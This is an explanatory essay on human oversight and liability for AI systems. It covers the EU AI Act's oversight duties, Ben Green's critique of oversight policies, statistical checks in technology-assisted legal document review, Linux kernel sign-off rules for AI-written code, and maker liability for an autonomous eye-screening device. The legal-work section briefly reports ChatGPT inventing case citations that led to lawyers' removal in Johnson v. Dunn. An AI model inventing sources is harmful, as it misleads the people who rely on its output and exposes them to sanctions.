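The EU's AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for selecting job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

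Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a tool that ranks job applicants must explain when the rankings are unreliable and provide a way to overrule them. A city council that uses the tool must choose recruiters who know enough to overrule the rankings and are free to do so. Neither duty requires a recruiter to reread every application, although Article 22 of the GDPR may still require a person to decide each one. The AI Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions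 for police and border authorities.

The division of duties can be hard to apply. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), who helped to assess a recruitment tool at a large public organisation, point out in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* that organisations may adapt a system after delivery, and that one organisation can be both developer and user. If the public organisation changed the weight the tool gives to work experience, the supplier's tests would no longer apply to the rankings recruiters see.

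An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Article 14 lists what human overseers must be able to do but doesn't set how many errors they must catch. McClune (2026) complains in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody says how companies should meet the oversight requirement, which is a little too strong given that list.

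### Does requiring a reviewer make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that the evidence shows people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies let agencies defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility for the algorithm's failures onto that official.

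Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then get to review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

Regulators already reject token review, as defenders of the existing rules can point out. Uber faces a large fine, now under appeal, for having a reviewer in name only. But regulators mostly look at whether reviewers had authority, information and training, which does not show that they notice errors. Anthropic's testers had full power to refuse dangerous commands but approved 86% of them. The experimental evidence that Green demands would fill this gap.

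The right to a human decision also gives people someone to argue with. A driver whose account is blocked because someone else used their phone can explain this to a person who can unblock it. This is useful even if the reviewer would never have spotted the mistake unprompted. Green's criticism therefore applies more strongly to rules that rely on an official to catch errors in advance than to a right to challenge a decision afterwards. His remedy would also need changes for private companies, which do not normally submit their software to public review.

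### Document review in American lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side can ask the other for relevant documents, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer normally signs the response, certifying that they believe, after a reasonable inquiry, that it complies with the rules. If the response does not comply and the lawyer had no substantial justification, the court must impose a penalty.

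In 2012 Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, approved using software to choose documents from about three million emails in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. The plaintiffs objected that a lawyer could not properly certify the result. Peck answered that no lawyer could honestly certify such a large search as complete, whatever the method, and that the certification rule did not require it.

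People had not set a high standard for finding relevant documents. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron studied a search of about 40,000 documents in a case about a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least three quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found about a fifth.

Technology-assisted review usually works like this:

1. Lawyers who know the case label a sample of documents "relevant" or "not relevant".
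2. A classifier learns from the labels and scores the remaining documents.
3. Reviewers read the documents with high scores, and the rest go into a discard pile.
4. Lawyers read a random sample of the discard pile to estimate how many relevant documents it contains.
5. If the estimate is acceptable, a lawyer signs the response.

Suppose a company has 500,000 documents. The classifier selects 60,000, and reviewers find that 48,000 of these are relevant. The lawyers then read 2,400 of the 440,000 discarded documents and find 24 relevant ones, or 1%.

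estimated number missed = 0.01 × 440,000 = 4,400

share of relevant documents found = 48,000 ÷ (48,000 + 4,400) = 92%

Finding 24 in 2,400 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.64% to 1.48%, so the company has probably found 88% to 94% of the relevant documents.

The 1% alone would reveal little. If reviewers had found only 4,000 relevant documents among those selected, the same discard sample would mean that the search had missed more than half:

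4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 4,400) = 48%

The labels in the final sample need particular care, because the side that makes them benefits if it finds few relevant documents there. In 2018 the court in the *Broiler Chicken* price-fixing litigation adopted a procedure that partly addresses this. An expert on the case reviews a mixture of documents that the software discarded, reviewers rejected or reviewers accepted, without knowing which are which. This prevents the expert from favouring the earlier decision, but it would not stop someone determined to hide a document. The court described a result of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate search, but not enough to prove one.

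### Language models in legal work

A language model can do the sorting without any training labels. Lawyers describe what makes a document relevant and refine the description by checking it against their own verdicts, as with the rubrics for LLM judges described earlier. They still need to label new documents for the final sample. Relativity, a large supplier of review software, announced in October 2025 that it would include its language-model reviewer in its standard package from early 2026.

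The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) accepts a similar approach to other documents. A lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise many contracts may not need to read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set showed the summaries to be accurate. The strength of this evidence depends on how similar the two sets are. A tool tested on short office leases may fail on long ones with many amendments.

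Courts are much stricter when a lawyer cites a case that does not exist. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over citations that ChatGPT had invented, although two of the lawyers had not used the tool. An audit showing that 98% of the firm's citations were real would have been no defence. The stricter standard is reasonable because a court filing contains perhaps a few dozen citations and a lawyer can check each one in minutes, whereas reading 440,000 discarded emails at one a minute would take more than 7,000 hours.

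### Signing off AI-assisted code

Programmers who contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a line beginning "Signed-off-by" to each change. The project's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding this line because only a person can legally make the certification it represents. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, check that its licence is compatible and take full responsibility for it. A separate line can name the AI tool.

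So the submitter is supposed to read all of the code, but those who handle it later rely on the signatures. One or more maintainers add their own signatures to a change before Linus Torvalds merges it into the kernel. A typical release contains more than 10,000 changes, too many for Torvalds to read closely.

The formal text of the sign-off covers the right to submit the code under an open-source licence. It does not cover whether the code works. Suppose a developer submits 300 lines from an AI tool, including a function copied from a company's private software and a bug that corrupts files. The copied function may make the certification false. The bug does not, but the developer is still responsible for it under the project's guidance. Maintainers will probably trust the developer's next change less as a result.

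Other projects doubt that anyone can make this certification for AI-written code. In 2025, QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, adopted a policy of declining such code because the legal status of the tools' output was too unclear for a contributor to vouch for it. The two projects use the same certificate, so they disagree about whether a contributor can honestly sign it for AI-written code.

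### When the maker accepts liability

LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, is software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it as the first device to make such a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images.

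The company that makes it, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, argued in a 2020 article with Danny Tobey and Danton Char that makers of autonomous systems should do this, provided the clinic uses the system properly and for its approved purpose. So the clinic would still be responsible for blurred photographs or for failing to pass on a referral. In Utah's prescribing pilots, the company can likewise be sued.

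The American Medical Association has asked for the same arrangement since 2019. Under its policy, developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnoses and must accept it, for instance through insurance and their contracts with users. But the Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians should be accountable for harm from AI they choose to use. That position suits tools that advise a physician better than tools that make the diagnosis themselves.

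In the trial that led to the authorisation, the system detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Suppose clinics screen 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The system will miss about 13 of them and send about 84 healthy people to a specialist. The maker can estimate what its promise will cost. If one missed case in 500 leads to a claim of $300,000:

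cost per person screened = 0.1 × 0.128 × (1 ÷ 500) × $300,000 = $7.68

A maker that pays for the system's errors has a financial reason to keep auditing it, because if the miss rate doubled, the cost would too. A clinic that only bought the system might not notice the increase.

No reported judgment appears to have tested this promise. One difficult question is whether a single missed case counts as a failure. If a patient loses their sight after a wrong all-clear, the maker could argue that the system worked as described, since it was known to miss about one case in eight. A promise to cover every misdiagnosis would still require the maker to pay. Ordinary product liability might not, because the patient would usually have to show that the product was defective. The patient may also be unable to enforce a promise in the contract between the maker and the clinic, because the patient is not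 a party to it.

The EU is making some of these claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require an injured person to prove that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective. A maker that kept no audit records could still find it hard to rebut the patient's case.

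### The evidence a court or regulator would want

Few of these rules list the statistics that an organisation must keep. Their purposes suggest that a court or regulator would ask for the following:

| Who has to answer | Labels | Calibration | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation that needs a person in each decision | Each reviewer's decision and reasons | How often the system errs, and how strongly its score predicts the final decision | Whether reviewers catch errors planted to test them |
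| Lawyer who signs for a document search | Who labelled the samples, and what they counted as relevant | The estimated share of relevant documents found, with its margin | A random sample of the discard pile |
| Programmer who signs off code | Comments from the people who reviewed it | Which faults the automated tests can and cannot detect | Bugs found after release, traced to the change that caused them |
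| Maker of a diagnostic system | Who graded the reference images, and how often they disagreed | Error rates for each version, camera and group of patients | Random checks of results, including all-clears |

The AI Act will require much of this from providers of high-risk systems, who will have to document how they labelled their data, state how accurate the system is and monitor it after sale. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) points out that the Act requires high-quality data without specifying what quality means when experts disagree. The paper's example is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer diagnosed only when at least 10% of the cells in a bone marrow sample are abnormal plasma cells. Specialists classify borderline cells differently, so one may count 9% and another 11% in the same sample. If the system reports 10.5%, it is wrong by the first specialist's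 labels and right by the second's, and a court that saw only the combined label would not know that the specialists had disagreed.
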